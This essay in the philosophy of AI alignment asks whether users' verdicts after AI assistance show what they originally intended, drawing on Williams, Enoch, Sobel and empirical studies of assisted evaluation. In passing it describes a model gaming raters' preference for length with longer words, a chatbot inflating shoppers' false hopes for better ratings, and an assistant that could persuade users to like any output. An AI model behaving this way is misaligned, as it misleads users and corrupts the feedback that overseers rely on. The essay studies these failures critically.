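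An AI city planner might believe that residents would agree to a layout if they knew better, and build it even though most of them dislike it. The planner might count as intent aligned if "want" includes informed preferences, but not if it includes only what people intend now. Under the narrower meaning, however, developers need a further argument before they can use assisted verdicts as evidence of what a user wants.

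### When the thing is not what the user intended

The fourth step looks most plausible in a case from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix this stuff with tonic and drink it, and only thinks he has. The man's belief would still explain why he drank it, and he would be acting rationally given that belief.

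Williams describes the man's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, the desire depends on a false belief. If he wants to drink gin, there is nothing wrong with the desire, and his mistake is about how to satisfy it. The second description also fits what he intended, since he would have said "gin" if asked beforehand. So when he learns the truth and puts the bottle down, his refusal is good evidence of an intention he already had.

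The same thing can happen with software. Someone asks an AI system for a program that deletes duplicate photos, and the program also deletes some originals. The user cannot read the code, so an assistant runs it on a test folder and reports the loss. When the user rejects the program, they apply a standard they already had when they made the request.

Even the drinker's case supports the fourth step only for some facts. Suppose a friend also tells him that alcohol reacts badly with his medicine, and he decides to drink plain tonic water. If fully informed, he would want the tonic water, yet he had intended to drink gin. The fact about the petrol shows that the bottle does not match his intention, while the fact about the medicine gives him a reason to change that intention. A standard of full information includes both facts because both are relevant to what he should drink.

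### When the user would drop the project

In another invented case, Ben asks an agent to build a website for a bakery he plans to open, and the agent builds exactly what he described. While Ben is judging the site, his assistant tells him that the city is about to close the bakery's street for two years of construction. He gives up on the bakery and no longer wants the site. His preference has changed, but the site is still what he intended when he asked for it.

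If Ben now gives the site a low mark, the reward model will learn to treat the site as flawed, even though he would have been happy with the same site for a bakery on another street. Developers could avoid this error by asking him separately whether the site is what he ordered and whether he still wants it.

The site can match Ben's intention even if his bakery won't be profitable. Someone might object that he wanted the site only in order to run a profitable bakery, so it fails to serve what he really intended, just as the petrol fails to serve the drinker's wish for gin. But people place nearly every order for some further purpose. Ben may want the bakery for its profits, and the profits to send his daughter to college. If the site stopped matching his intention whenever one of these plans was going to fail, an agent would have to examine most of his life before filling the order, and it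 would have an excuse to rewrite almost any request.

Williams sets a similar limit on reasons for action. A person can have a reason they don't know about because they are unaware of some fact, but that fact must bear on the action fairly closely and immediately. Otherwise, we say only that the person would have a reason if they knew the fact. The contents of a bottle bear directly on a decision to drink from it, while the construction affects Ben's website only through his other plans. Williams does not work out exactly where the limit lies, and there may be no exact limit for intentions either.

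Ben's assistant was still right to tell him about the construction on the street. If he then cancels the project, he intends not to open the bakery. But he formed that intention after hearing about the construction, so it isn't evidence of what he intended when he placed the order.

### When the user had no intention on the point

Sometimes the user has not made up their mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that preferences can be underspecified as well as misinformed, harmful or adapted to a person's circumstances. Ana, for instance, never considered whether her heroine should go home at the end of the novel or stay in the magical country. Either ending could be hopeful. The agent sends the heroine home. Ana's assistant then describes the other ending, and Ana decides she likes it better and marks the book down a little.

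Such gaps are probably common. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial so that people can fill in the details later as needed. Gabriel infers that an AI system working at speed could face choices on which the user's explicit intentions give incomplete guidance.

Users already intend some of what they leave unsaid. Ana did not ask for a plot without contradictions, but she would have confirmed at once, without any new information, that she wanted one. Gabriel similarly says that an agent that understood the intention behind a mundane task would know not to destroy property while carrying it out.

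Ana would have had to think about the heroine's ending. Her answer might have depended on which ending the assistant described first or more warmly, so two honest assistants could have received different answers. Neither answer would reveal what she intended when she ordered the book, because she had no intention about the ending. Li cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Inconsistent choices can have many causes, but one may be that people sometimes make up their minds as they answer.

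Ana's decision does not show what she had in mind for this book, though she has made no mistake and the decision may be good training data for the next book she orders.

### Why information should carry authority

Unlike Ben's and Ana's new verdicts, the drinker's refusal is clear evidence of an earlier intention. We might still trust all three simply because each person now knows more than before. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify this trust. He criticizes theories on which something is good for a person because they would want it if they were informed, but his question applies to any proposal to improve a judgment before relying on it.

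Enoch's main argument, which Sobel sets out in detail, uses the example of a watch. You can learn the time by looking at your watch, and you can make this more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". There would then be no reason to charge the battery for the sake of accuracy.

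A judgment tracks a fact if the fact holds independently of the judgment, as the time does of a watch. It constitutes the fact if the judgment makes it so, as parents' choice of a name makes it their baby's name. Enoch's opponents believe that informed wants constitute a person's good, so they cannot say that information makes those wants more accurate, because on their view there is no independent fact for the wants to match. Enoch calls this appeal to accuracy the natural answer to why anyone should idealize. He accepts it for watches but argues that his opponents cannot use it, and he then considers three other answers they might give.

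His opponents could say instead that informed wants give the right results. A theory based on all actual wants would imply that drinking the petrol is good for the drinker, while a theory based on informed wants would not. Philosophers call a theory extensionally adequate if it gives the right verdict in every case. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that the informed-wants theory passes this test. But many theories could give the same verdicts, so he thinks a theory needs further support. AI developers face a similar problem. They can show that assistance helps by comparing assisted verdicts with known answers, as Jain and colleagues did for fact-checking. To trust the verdicts where nobody knows the answer, they also need to explain why it helps.

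A further defense comes from ordinary practice. Lewis pointed out that people tend to trust what they want after imagining something more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, and they expect a fuller picture to help them find out which. On this view, people treat their informed wants as evidence that something is good, so their practice does not show that those wants make it good.

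Finally, a theorist could concede that the ordinary idea of value is confused and propose a replacement that preserves its useful parts. Enoch admits that his argument does not count against such revisionary theories. Sobel replies that this makes Enoch's conclusion much weaker, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all meant their theories to be revisionary. A developer could likewise stipulate that, in training, "intention" means the assisted verdict. That would be consistent, but it would abandon the aim of building agents that do what the user intends in the ordinary sense.

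### Sobel's reply

Sobel doubts that philosophers adopted full-information theories to get answers they had already decided were right. Critics of these theories often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted a theory to produce particular answers would probably not choose one whose answers are so hard to discover.

He thinks Enoch has missed the best reason for idealizing, and he explains it with a test of which ice cream flavor a person likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavors and make sure they are equally hungry for each one. The tester would also vary the order, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste affects the first flavor. None of this requires the tester to know the person's favorite in advance. The precautions help the person find out what each flavor is really like, which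 is an independent fact, without assuming any independent fact about which flavor the person ought to prefer.

This allows Sobel to accept Enoch's point about the watch. Information makes a person's picture of an option more accurate, and the desire they then have can still be what makes the option good for them. Sobel also explains why accuracy should matter to someone who thinks that a person's good depends on what they want. A person whose desire rests on a false picture wants the option as they imagine it, so in a sense they do not want the option as it is. Sobel allows that in another sense they do want it, but he thinks people have this mismatch in mind when they say they did not "really" want something.

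Sobel mentions another possible rationale, that wants formed with complete and accurate facts belong to a more ideally rational person. He sets it aside because it does not seem to be what the theorists had in mind. Williams asks only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis asks only for completely accurate powers of imagination.

Sobel's main argument is a fairly convincing answer to Enoch. It explains why information matters without assuming that some things are good independently of what people want. It gives less support to the claim that informed preferences are intentions. Even if a person's old desire was not really for its object, they may not have had the new desire all along. Butter pecan ice cream, Sobel's example of a good that someone does not yet want, may suit a person who has never tried it, but that person does not already intend to order it.

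Sobel's argument also depends on what counts as the object of a desire. Ben understood the website accurately but was wrong about the street's future. He really wanted the website if the object of his desire was the website itself, but not if the object includes everything that would follow from having it. On the second reading, though, hardly anyone really wants anything, since people rarely foresee all the consequences of what they ask for.

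The ice cream test also works unusually well because testers have a good idea of what interferes with taste, whereas nobody has an equally good list for judgments about a novel or a city plan. Sobel accepts that his kind of theory is more contentious outside matters of taste, although he notes that Enoch's objection was meant to work even on the theory's own terms. He also says that the less an idealization can promise an accurate picture, the less his rationale supports it. That could be a problem for Ana's two-page summary, at least where her verdict depends on something the summary leaves out.

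Enoch and Sobel also disagree about which wants such a theory should start from. Enoch thinks it should start from actual wants, because the theory was supposed to connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel replies that people do not usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. They happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires would be foreign to them.

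The fourth step does hold in the restaurant example. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book whichever restaurant she would like best if she knew them all. She intends the agent to act on her informed preference, so her verdict after learning about the restaurants is good evidence of what she asked for. If she instead asks for a table at a particular restaurant, she has not delegated the choice. The agent can tell her about a better place, but it should not book it without asking her.

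Enoch responded to Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in a theory can be. Assistance can also play more than one role in evaluation, since it may help the user recognize an existing intention or form a new one.

### Measuring an intention or making one

Whatever is true about a person's good, there is often an independent fact about what they intended. People form intentions at particular times and leave evidence of them, such as the wording of an order, their stated reasons for it and the samples they approved. A user's verdict on whether the output matches the order can therefore be right or wrong, so developers can say that assistance makes the verdict more accurate, as a fresh battery does for a watch. Enoch argues that his opponents cannot give this natural answer.

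The drawback of this answer is that if the user's intention is an independent fact, help that changes the user's goal introduces an error into the measurement of that intention. If the argument against hopeful endings persuades Ana, her new mark misrepresents her order, even if the argument was a good one and she is glad to have heard it.

If the user had no intention, the assistant had no independent fact to help measure. Ana's decision that the heroine should stay in the magical country partly creates the intention that the training process then attributes to her. Enoch's question now applies to the choice of assistant. Another assistant might have led her to a different decision, and neither decision would reflect what she had intended more accurately than the other.

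So a developer who chooses Ana's assistant needs a reason other than accuracy. Perhaps Ana picked the assistant herself, heard about both endings in a random order, or can easily change her mind later. These are good reasons to respect her decision, but they are not evidence that she had already made it when she ordered the book. To align AI with informed preferences, someone has to choose what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter" to apply to the preferences we observe. He notes that applying one means the approach is no longer strictly empiricist.

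If verdicts define intentions, success may also become trivial. Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* recalls a king in the work of Antoine de Saint-Exupéry who commands only what would happen anyway, so his commands never guide anyone. Some critics think a theory that bases a person's reasons on that person's own desires is just as ineffective. Whether or not the comparison is fair to the theory, training carries a similar danger. An assistant that talked users into liking whatever the agent produced would make the agent look perfectly aligned, even if the agent had become no better at following orders.

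Most orders probably contain both settled and open points. Ana had decided that the book should be hopeful and suitable for twelve-year-olds, but had not thought about where the heroine should live. Her single mark for the novel covers all of these points. Gabriel describes a related difficulty in inferring what people want from what they do, since many different reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. A low mark from Ana is similarly ambiguous, because she may have found a flaw, decided a point she had left open, or changed her mind.

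### Informing means and altering ends

Developers therefore need a way to separate help that improves the measurement from help that changes the intention. A distinction from the philosopher Donald Hubin might provide one. He holds that a person's reasons rest on their actual intrinsic desires, meaning what they now want for its own sake, and that information shows them how to satisfy those desires. Hubin (1991) gives the example of a desire to watch the late show every night. The desire might be irrational if it got in the way of things that matter more to you, but that would not show that it was irrational in itself.

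According to Sobel, Hubin treats a person's disappointment at getting what they thought they wanted as a sign that they never intrinsically desired it, but not as what makes this true. In Enoch's terms, the later reaction tracks an earlier fact. A developer would like to say the same of an assisted verdict. The view suggests that assistants may tell users anything about how well an output serves the users' ends but must leave those ends alone.

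Enoch objects that Hubin, too, owes an explanation of why intrinsic desires count when others do not. Sobel takes this to mean that Enoch would ask the same question even about information that only concerns means. The question is easier to answer for a user's orders, because people usually ask for things with a purpose in mind and want to know if the result will not serve it.

The rule gives the right result for the drinker, who learns only that the petrol will not give him what he wants. It also excludes an argument that makes Ana stop caring about hope. But it gives the wrong result for Ben. News of the construction doesn't change his ends but shows that a bakery on that street is a poor means to them, so the rule allows his low mark even though the agent built exactly what he ordered. People intend means as well as ends, so help that doesn't change the user's ends can still lead them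 to judge something other than what they ordered.

The boundary between means and ends is also unclear. Williams points out that practical reasoning involves more than finding ways to cause what a person wants. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining, and if they choose a concert, the concert is part of the entertaining evening rather than a cause of it. Ana's wish for a hopeful book is similar. Suppose the assistant shows her a story in which the heroine loses everything but learns that she can bear it, and Ana decides that this is hopeful too. She may have found another way to get what she wanted, or she may have changed what she wanted, and perhaps nothing about her earlier state of mind determines which.

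True information can also change a person's ends without any argument. Williams notes that a person may lose a desire once they have a more concrete sense of what satisfying it would involve. Suppose Ana wants a terrifying villain for its own sake, but stops wanting it after the assistant plays her a recording of a child crying over the villain's first scene. The assistant has only told her about a consequence of the book, which the rule permits, but she has lost one of her ends.

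The largest difficulty is that almost any change of end can count as a discovery about means if the end is described generally enough. Sobel acknowledges that someone could say the taster in his ice cream test wanted an enjoyable flavor all along and only learned which one it was. Similarly, if Ana's end is "a good book", the argument that hopeful endings are dishonest only gives her information about what makes a book good.

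Williams discusses a similar way of speaking about a patient who consistently denies any interest in his health. People may still say that he has a reason to take his medicine because they think that "really at some level he must want to be well". They may be right about him, but Williams insists that a person can lack this desire even after deliberating without false beliefs. If an assistant can attribute deeper ends to users without evidence, it can present any change of mind as a discovery of what they wanted all along.

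Evidence from before the assistance makes it harder to treat an informed preference as the original intention. Suppose Ana wrote in her order that she wanted a hopeful book because cheerful stories get children to read more. If a study then showed that children finish more sad books than cheerful ones, she would learn that she had chosen a poor means to her stated end. If she wrote only that the book should be hopeful, the same study might still persuade her to accept a sad one, but it would not show that she had ordered a sad book.

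## Telling the evaluator facts and likely consequences

Plain facts are the easiest kind of help for an assistant to defend. When the drinker learned about the petrol, or the user learned that the photo program deleted originals, they changed their verdict because they had corrected a belief, while still wanting what they had wanted before.

Forecasts can work the same way. Ana's novel is finished, but only a few test readers have seen it, and whether it suits twelve-year-olds depends partly on what happens when they read it. If her assistant correctly predicts what will happen, Ana can judge the book by her original standard.

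But Ana's verdict is good evidence of what she intended only if the information is true and she weighs it herself instead of copying the assistant's opinion. Someone also has to decide which facts she hears.

### Assistance that only informs

In the 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, says he would like to start from an ideal of purely informational help, "a philosophical notion of, just give people information", and bend it a little to make it practical. At first the AI would only list every step it proposes to take, which a person could check but which would be incredibly slow. Developers could then train a model to predict which steps the person would endorse, and let the AI take a step without asking when the prediction is confident enough. The steps it takes on its own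 would still depend on what people approve when they have the information in front of them.

Irving also likes this approach because developers need to know less about human values to use it. An assistant can report a contradiction in Ana's plot without a theory of why she wants a hopeful book. Irving admits this is only approximately true. Someone still has to decide, for example, that the AI should refuse to help a terrorist, and Irving would rely on other people's judgment for that.

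He thinks the hardest part, and most of the philosophical difficulty, is the first step, trusting the information. An AI can make something up, repeat an error from a bad source, or actively deceive. It can also learn errors from raters who reward answers that only look correct. Irving saw a harmless version of this in early experiments at OpenAI. Raters thought long answers sounded smarter, so the model always used as many words as the researchers allowed, and it used longer words, which got around the limit. Much of the model's apparent quality disappeared once the researchers corrected for length.

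Irving concludes that much of alignment work will be designing the human side of the process, with careful experiments on how people judge. Several research teams have since run such experiments.

### When raters copy the assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how much an assistant should tell people who check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and each sentence had a trusted label of "accurate" or "inaccurate". Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment. It matched the labels 87.7% of the time, while ordinary raters working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was more accurate.

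Nine groups of raters then received different parts of the AI's work, while a tenth group had no help. On those 280 sentences, average accuracy rose significantly only for raters who saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or judgment. When the AI's hidden judgment was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference.

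Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did even better when the AI was right, scoring 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the interface had warned them that the material could mislead. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. They also found over-reliance when raters saw the AI's overall judgment and a confidence score, but no evidence. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments side by side neither misled nor helped them.

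Over-reliance on the AI undermines the rationale for AI-assisted evaluation. If a rater copies the AI's judgment, the reward model is trained on the AI's opinion as if it were the rater's. Withholding the AI's judgment makes copying harder, because the rater has to reach their own verdict from the quotations.

We can learn less from the experiment about assistants that choose bad evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final judgment was right, and point out that the quotations may have been useful even when it was wrong. An assistant that quoted only one side could probably mislead raters without stating an opinion.

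In a later round, raters from the same pool, now more practiced, averaged 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Evidence alone, previously the best kind of help, no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full package of reasoning, judgments and confidence scores now reduced it. An assistant that suits Ana for her first novel may therefore not suit her for her tenth.

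In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem across a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception by an AI, and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. One assistant offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Another divided the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

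Overall accuracy hardly changed. Groups of three raters got 62.5% of items right without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But they became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On items that the first assistant's underlying model got wrong on its own, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. For the second assistant, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The groups made up for this by agreeing with the AI more often when it was right.

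Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the results do not prove that the assistance caused the difference, but some details suggest how it could have. On a test of deception by AI models, the first assistant's favored answer was sometimes wrong when another answer it listed was right. In those cases, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one, although they could not see which answer the assistant favored. On a set of questions about different cultures, the second assistant filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people who had joined the process to supply what the AI lacked were mostly reviewing its answers.

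AI judges can make a similar mistake. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker AI model decide whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle was correct. In some runs the judge read only the stronger model's defense of its solution, and in others it also read a critic's view. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairs tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

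In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solutions less often once a critic had spoken, and summarized its disagreement when they should have verified it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that one critique brought most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to report a flaw without arguing further.

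Ana can verify the contradiction in her novel in a few minutes if her assistant names the chapter where the character dies and the chapter where he reappears. She cannot check the report about frightened readers in the same way, because it concerns events outside the book and she is using it to predict how other readers will react.

### Judging before the consequences arrive

People often predict badly even when the outcome affects only them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people used plans written by language models to answer multi-step math and trivia questions. Before each question, participants saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The software then gave them one of the two at random. From 4,388 attempts, the researchers estimated which plan in each pair had helped more, adjusting for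 participants' skill.

The plan most people picked was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the math pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Individuals also did not know which plan suited them personally, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

Balepur and colleagues asked participants for a prediction, though they call the resulting choices preferences. Everyone had the same goal, to reach the right answer quickly, and the twelve most successful users each earned an extra $50. People failed to recognize the better means to a goal they already had, which is the kind of mistake that information should correct.

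The researchers looked at all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. Some flaws appeared only when somebody tried the plan. In one case, users had to find out which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The popular plan used a single search, which sent one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer. Reading the plans more carefully would not have revealed this, but an assistant could have run the searches and reported what happened.

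Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built this kind of information into training because people usually rate an AI's advice before they have experienced the results. A shopper who asks a store's chatbot about televisions may leave delighted and discover only later that the chatbot was wrong about the screen. If developers train the chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation, it gets more reward for raising the shopper's hopes, even if those hopes are false.

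They express the difference in two formulas. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and θ the user's preferences. U(s, z; θ) is how well things can be expected to turn out for the user from there. A rating given on the spot reflects the foresight value:

E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from what the user now believes.

A rating given after the outcome reflects the hindsight value:

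E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world.

The chatbot can inflate the first value by influencing the user's beliefs, without helping anyone. It can't inflate the second value this way, because the world model doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. Liang and colleagues use an AI model to simulate what the shopper would do and how it would turn out, instead of relying on real purchases, and then collect the feedback. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

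For training, another language model played the shopper. The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, each given a shopping requirement such as a television with 8K resolution. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the conventionally trained chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight-trained one 3.69. Buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The conventional chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight-trained one's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item, and the rate was 64% for the conventional chatbot and 23% for the hindsight-trained one.

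This is strong evidence that information about consequences can reveal when a rating rested on false hopes. But θ is the same in both formulas, so the theory assumes that learning the outcome changes only what users believe. The experiment guaranteed this by telling each participant what to look for. Users who set their own requirements may revise them when they learn the outcome. A shopper who ordered an 8K television and then learns that almost nothing is filmed in 8K may give the chatbot a low rating, even though it sold them what they asked for.

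The simulation also has to be accurate, which isn't guaranteed even though Liang and colleagues are correct that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a world model it cannot influence. Balepur and colleagues had an AI agent carry out the same plans as their human participants, and the plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people in only 57.3% of math pairs and 62.7% of trivia pairs. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, so simulated trials may be more informative now. Ana would still want to know whether her test readers were real children or simulated ones.

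### Accurate verdicts and faithful ones

These experiments all compare verdicts with a standard that somebody fixed in advance.

| Study | What people or AI judges had to decide | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Whether a sentence is accurate | Labels from high-quality raters |
| Shi and colleagues | Questions from eight safety-related datasets | Reference answers |
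| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a solution is correct | Test cases or a hidden solution |
| Balepur and colleagues | Which plan will help more | The plan that led to more correct and faster answers |
| Liang and colleagues | What to buy, and how good the chatbot was | A requirement set by the researchers |

These studies therefore measure whether a verdict is accurate, meaning that it gets the facts about the output right. None of them measures whether a verdict is faithful, meaning that it matches what the user intended to have done, because the participants were not judging work they had requested for their own purposes. Even the items that Shi and colleagues class as concerning alignment and values needed reliable reference answers.

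For many orders, the difference between accuracy and faithfulness is small. If the only question about the photo program is whether it deletes originals, a user who gets that fact right will also give a faithful verdict. But if Ben gives his bakery website a low mark because of the construction, the mark is accurate about the site's prospects but unfaithful to his order. None of the measures in the table would have caught this, and an assistant could pass all of the tests and still produce many such marks.

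Jain and colleagues explain why AI will continue to need human raters by citing human preferences as an area in which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than an AI. That seems right about what a person prefers now. But if the definition covers whatever people prefer after an assistant has spoken to them, no assistant could ever make their verdicts about their preferences less accurate, because each new verdict would be correct by definition.

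Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that nobody can verify a paper's novelty or importance at the time of review, so attempts to improve reviewers, including with AI, have no stable target. They would rather limit the power of any single judgment, for instance by preventing the reviewer who writes a critique from also turning it into a recommendation to accept or reject. Similarly, the version of Jain and colleagues' assistant that worked best supplied evidence and left the conclusion to someone else.

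Ana's case is a little more hopeful than theirs because her order existed before the assistant spoke. But none of these experiments recorded such an order, and a developer who reports that assisted raters are 91% accurate has not yet shown that they are faithful.

### Lessons from patient decision aids

Medicine has a much longer record of informing people and then checking whether their choices fit their values. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone deciding, for example, whether to have surgery or a screening test. It describes the options, including their benefits and harms, and helps the patient think about which of these matter most to them. Patients use it alongside a conversation with their doctor.

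*Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a 2024 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which often meant general information. The aids improved knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and people who used them were almost twice as likely to understand the risks accurately. They also felt clearer about their values and were less likely to leave the decision to the doctor.

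The review's main measure is whether patients chose the option that fitted their informed values, which is closer to faithfulness than anything measured in the AI studies. People with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to choose that option (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers rate this evidence as only moderately certain, partly because it came from 21 of the 209 trials. The figure on knowledge came from 107.

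Health care research shows the same imbalance. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no agreement on how to define or measure an informed choice. In one of those reviews, 60 of 86 trials measured patients' knowledge and only 13 measured whether the choice matched their values. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found a single study that had checked for a match. In that study, choices matched values for 94.2% of people with the digital aid and 92.7% of people without it, so there was hardly any room for improvement. Researchers in both medicine and AI probably measure knowledge more often because it has right answers that a questionnaire can score.

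Some aids include explicit exercises to help patients work out what matters to them, such as rating each feature of the options. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of 33 articles on such exercises, found that they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about four percentage points. The gain is modest, but it suggests that people can have the facts and still need help connecting them to what they care about.

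Developers could borrow a practice from decision aid trials, which can record separately what patients know, what they care about and what they choose. Ana gives her novel only a single mark. If she also answered a few questions about the plot and the test readers, and said how much each point mattered to her, a developer could see whether a low mark came from a false belief.

The medical measure, however, does not detect whether informing someone changed her values. Cochrane's reviewers compare choices with "informed values", and Sprosen and colleagues quote one definition based on whether choices reflect the preferences of well-informed patients. Suppose a patient arrives determined to have an operation, learns how long recovery takes, and decides that being able to work this summer matters more. If she then declines the operation, her choice fits her informed values and counts as a success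 in the trial. That is reasonable in medicine, where she is still deciding what to do. But Ana has already placed an order, and an assistant would score just as well on this measure if it changed her values and then got a verdict that matched them.

The trials also don't settle what patients need to know. Sprosen and colleagues report that in one surgical trial 88% of patients wanted to hear how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. Women in a study of breast screening disagreed about whether they would want to hear about overdiagnosis, in which screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. In another study, experts wanted leaflets to contain detailed statistics, but participants preferred simple explanations. Whoever writes the leaflet has to decide what patients need to know before it can inform them.

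### Many ways to state the same facts

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, uses this difficulty to object to Brandt's test of whether a want would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. People confront a fact only through some representation of it, such as a sentence, a number or a picture, and different representations of the same fact can affect what a person wants in different ways. If so, the question of what someone would want once they faced the facts has no single answer until somebody chooses how to represent them.

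If ninety out of a hundred patients survive an operation, a surgeon can say that ninety survive or that ten die. Both sentences are true, and anyone can work out one from the other, but a nervous patient might agree to the operation after hearing the first and refuse it after hearing the second. Brandt's safeguards don't determine which sentence the surgeon should use, because neither contains evaluative language or relies on the surgeon's prestige, and the patient can vividly imagine what either describes.

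*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses Brandt's reply to a related objection, that some conceivable form of conditioning could remove almost any desire, so almost any desire would count as irrational. Brandt replied that he had designed his test to "keep some touch with reality". A desire is irrational only to the extent that repeatedly thinking of the facts would actually weaken it. The book rejects this reply because what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. That seems too quick, since there is usually a fact about whether a fuse would blow under a certain load, even if nobody ever applies that load. But Brandt's reply does not answer Velleman, because what would actually happen to the patient's fear depends on which sentence the patient repeats.

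An AI assistant has to make this choice constantly. A novel contains far more facts than anyone could report, so Ana's assistant has to select a few, order them and word them. The order alone can affect her judgment. A character's return from the dead looks like a mistake if Ana has just heard about the plot, but may look like part of the horror if she has just heard about frightened children. Irving's raters were impressed by longer words, which suggests that wording can affect a verdict even when it adds no information. Even an assistant that gives no opinions or arguments has to choose a representation, and the full-information standard doesn't specify which one.

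Perhaps the best reply is that the choice of form matters only when it changes the verdict. Ana could hear the same fact in several accurate forms, perhaps from different assistants. If her verdict changes, the facts alone have not settled the question, and a developer should not record either answer as her informed preference. A theory of a person's good might have to accept that such questions have no answer, but someone training an AI system can leave the mark out or ask Ana what she wants.

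The reply is stronger for orders than it was for Brandt's theory. Brandt needed representations that would bring out everything a person rationally wants, whereas Ana asked for a particular book, and her request makes some descriptions of it more relevant than others. For example, it matters to her order whether the ending is hopeful, but not how many commas the book has. She can also say in advance how she wants to receive certain information, such as by asking for the raw numbers whenever the assistant reports on test readers.

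This only partly solves the problem. An assistant can try only a few representations, and the first may affect how Ana interprets the rest. Someone still has to judge which representations are accurate, and a true sentence can still mislead. To know whether Ana has drawn a false conclusion from a true report, the assistant would also need some idea of what she already believes.

Ana's assistant could tell her in several ways that her plot contradicts itself. It could say that a dead character reappears without explanation, that two chapters disagree about a character and one added sentence would fix it, or that the heroine spends half the book grieving for someone who turns out to be alive. Ana should conclude from any of these that the story does not hold together, and she would have said beforehand that she wanted a story that does. The wording may still affect how many points she takes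 off. A developer can rely on her answer to learn whether the book has a flaw, but should be more careful about using it to learn how serious she finds that flaw.

The report that test readers found the ending frightening is less secure. Suppose six of twenty readers were frightened. The assistant can mention the six or the fourteen who weren't, and it can call the ending frightening or say that it gave some readers a scare. It can also leave out that the six were nine years old, which would make a true report nearly useless for predicting how twelve-year-olds will react. That omission is an error by any standard, because Ana's order specifies the age.

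The choice between the six and the fourteen is harder, since she didn't specify in her order how much fear a hopeful book may contain. If she rejects the book after hearing about the six and accepts it after hearing about the fourteen, she probably had no settled view on this when she ordered, and more numbers might not give her one. Ana has read only the first chapter, so she doesn't know whether this ending frightens children in a way they enjoy or in a way that keeps them awake afterwards.

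## Knowing what an outcome is like to live with

Ana could learn what kind of fright the ending causes by reading it, but not from any count of frightened readers. Most full-information theories would count not knowing this as a gap in her information, because under them an informed person must know what each option is like to experience. Sidgwick's perfect forecast is emotional as well as intellectual, and Lewis requires the person to imagine each option as fully as possible.

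The two-page summary that Ana's assistant offers her falls far short of ideal information. But in the mid-1990s Sobel and Rosati each argued that even an ideally informed person could not know what every one of their options would be like to live with.

### Experiences that exclude one another

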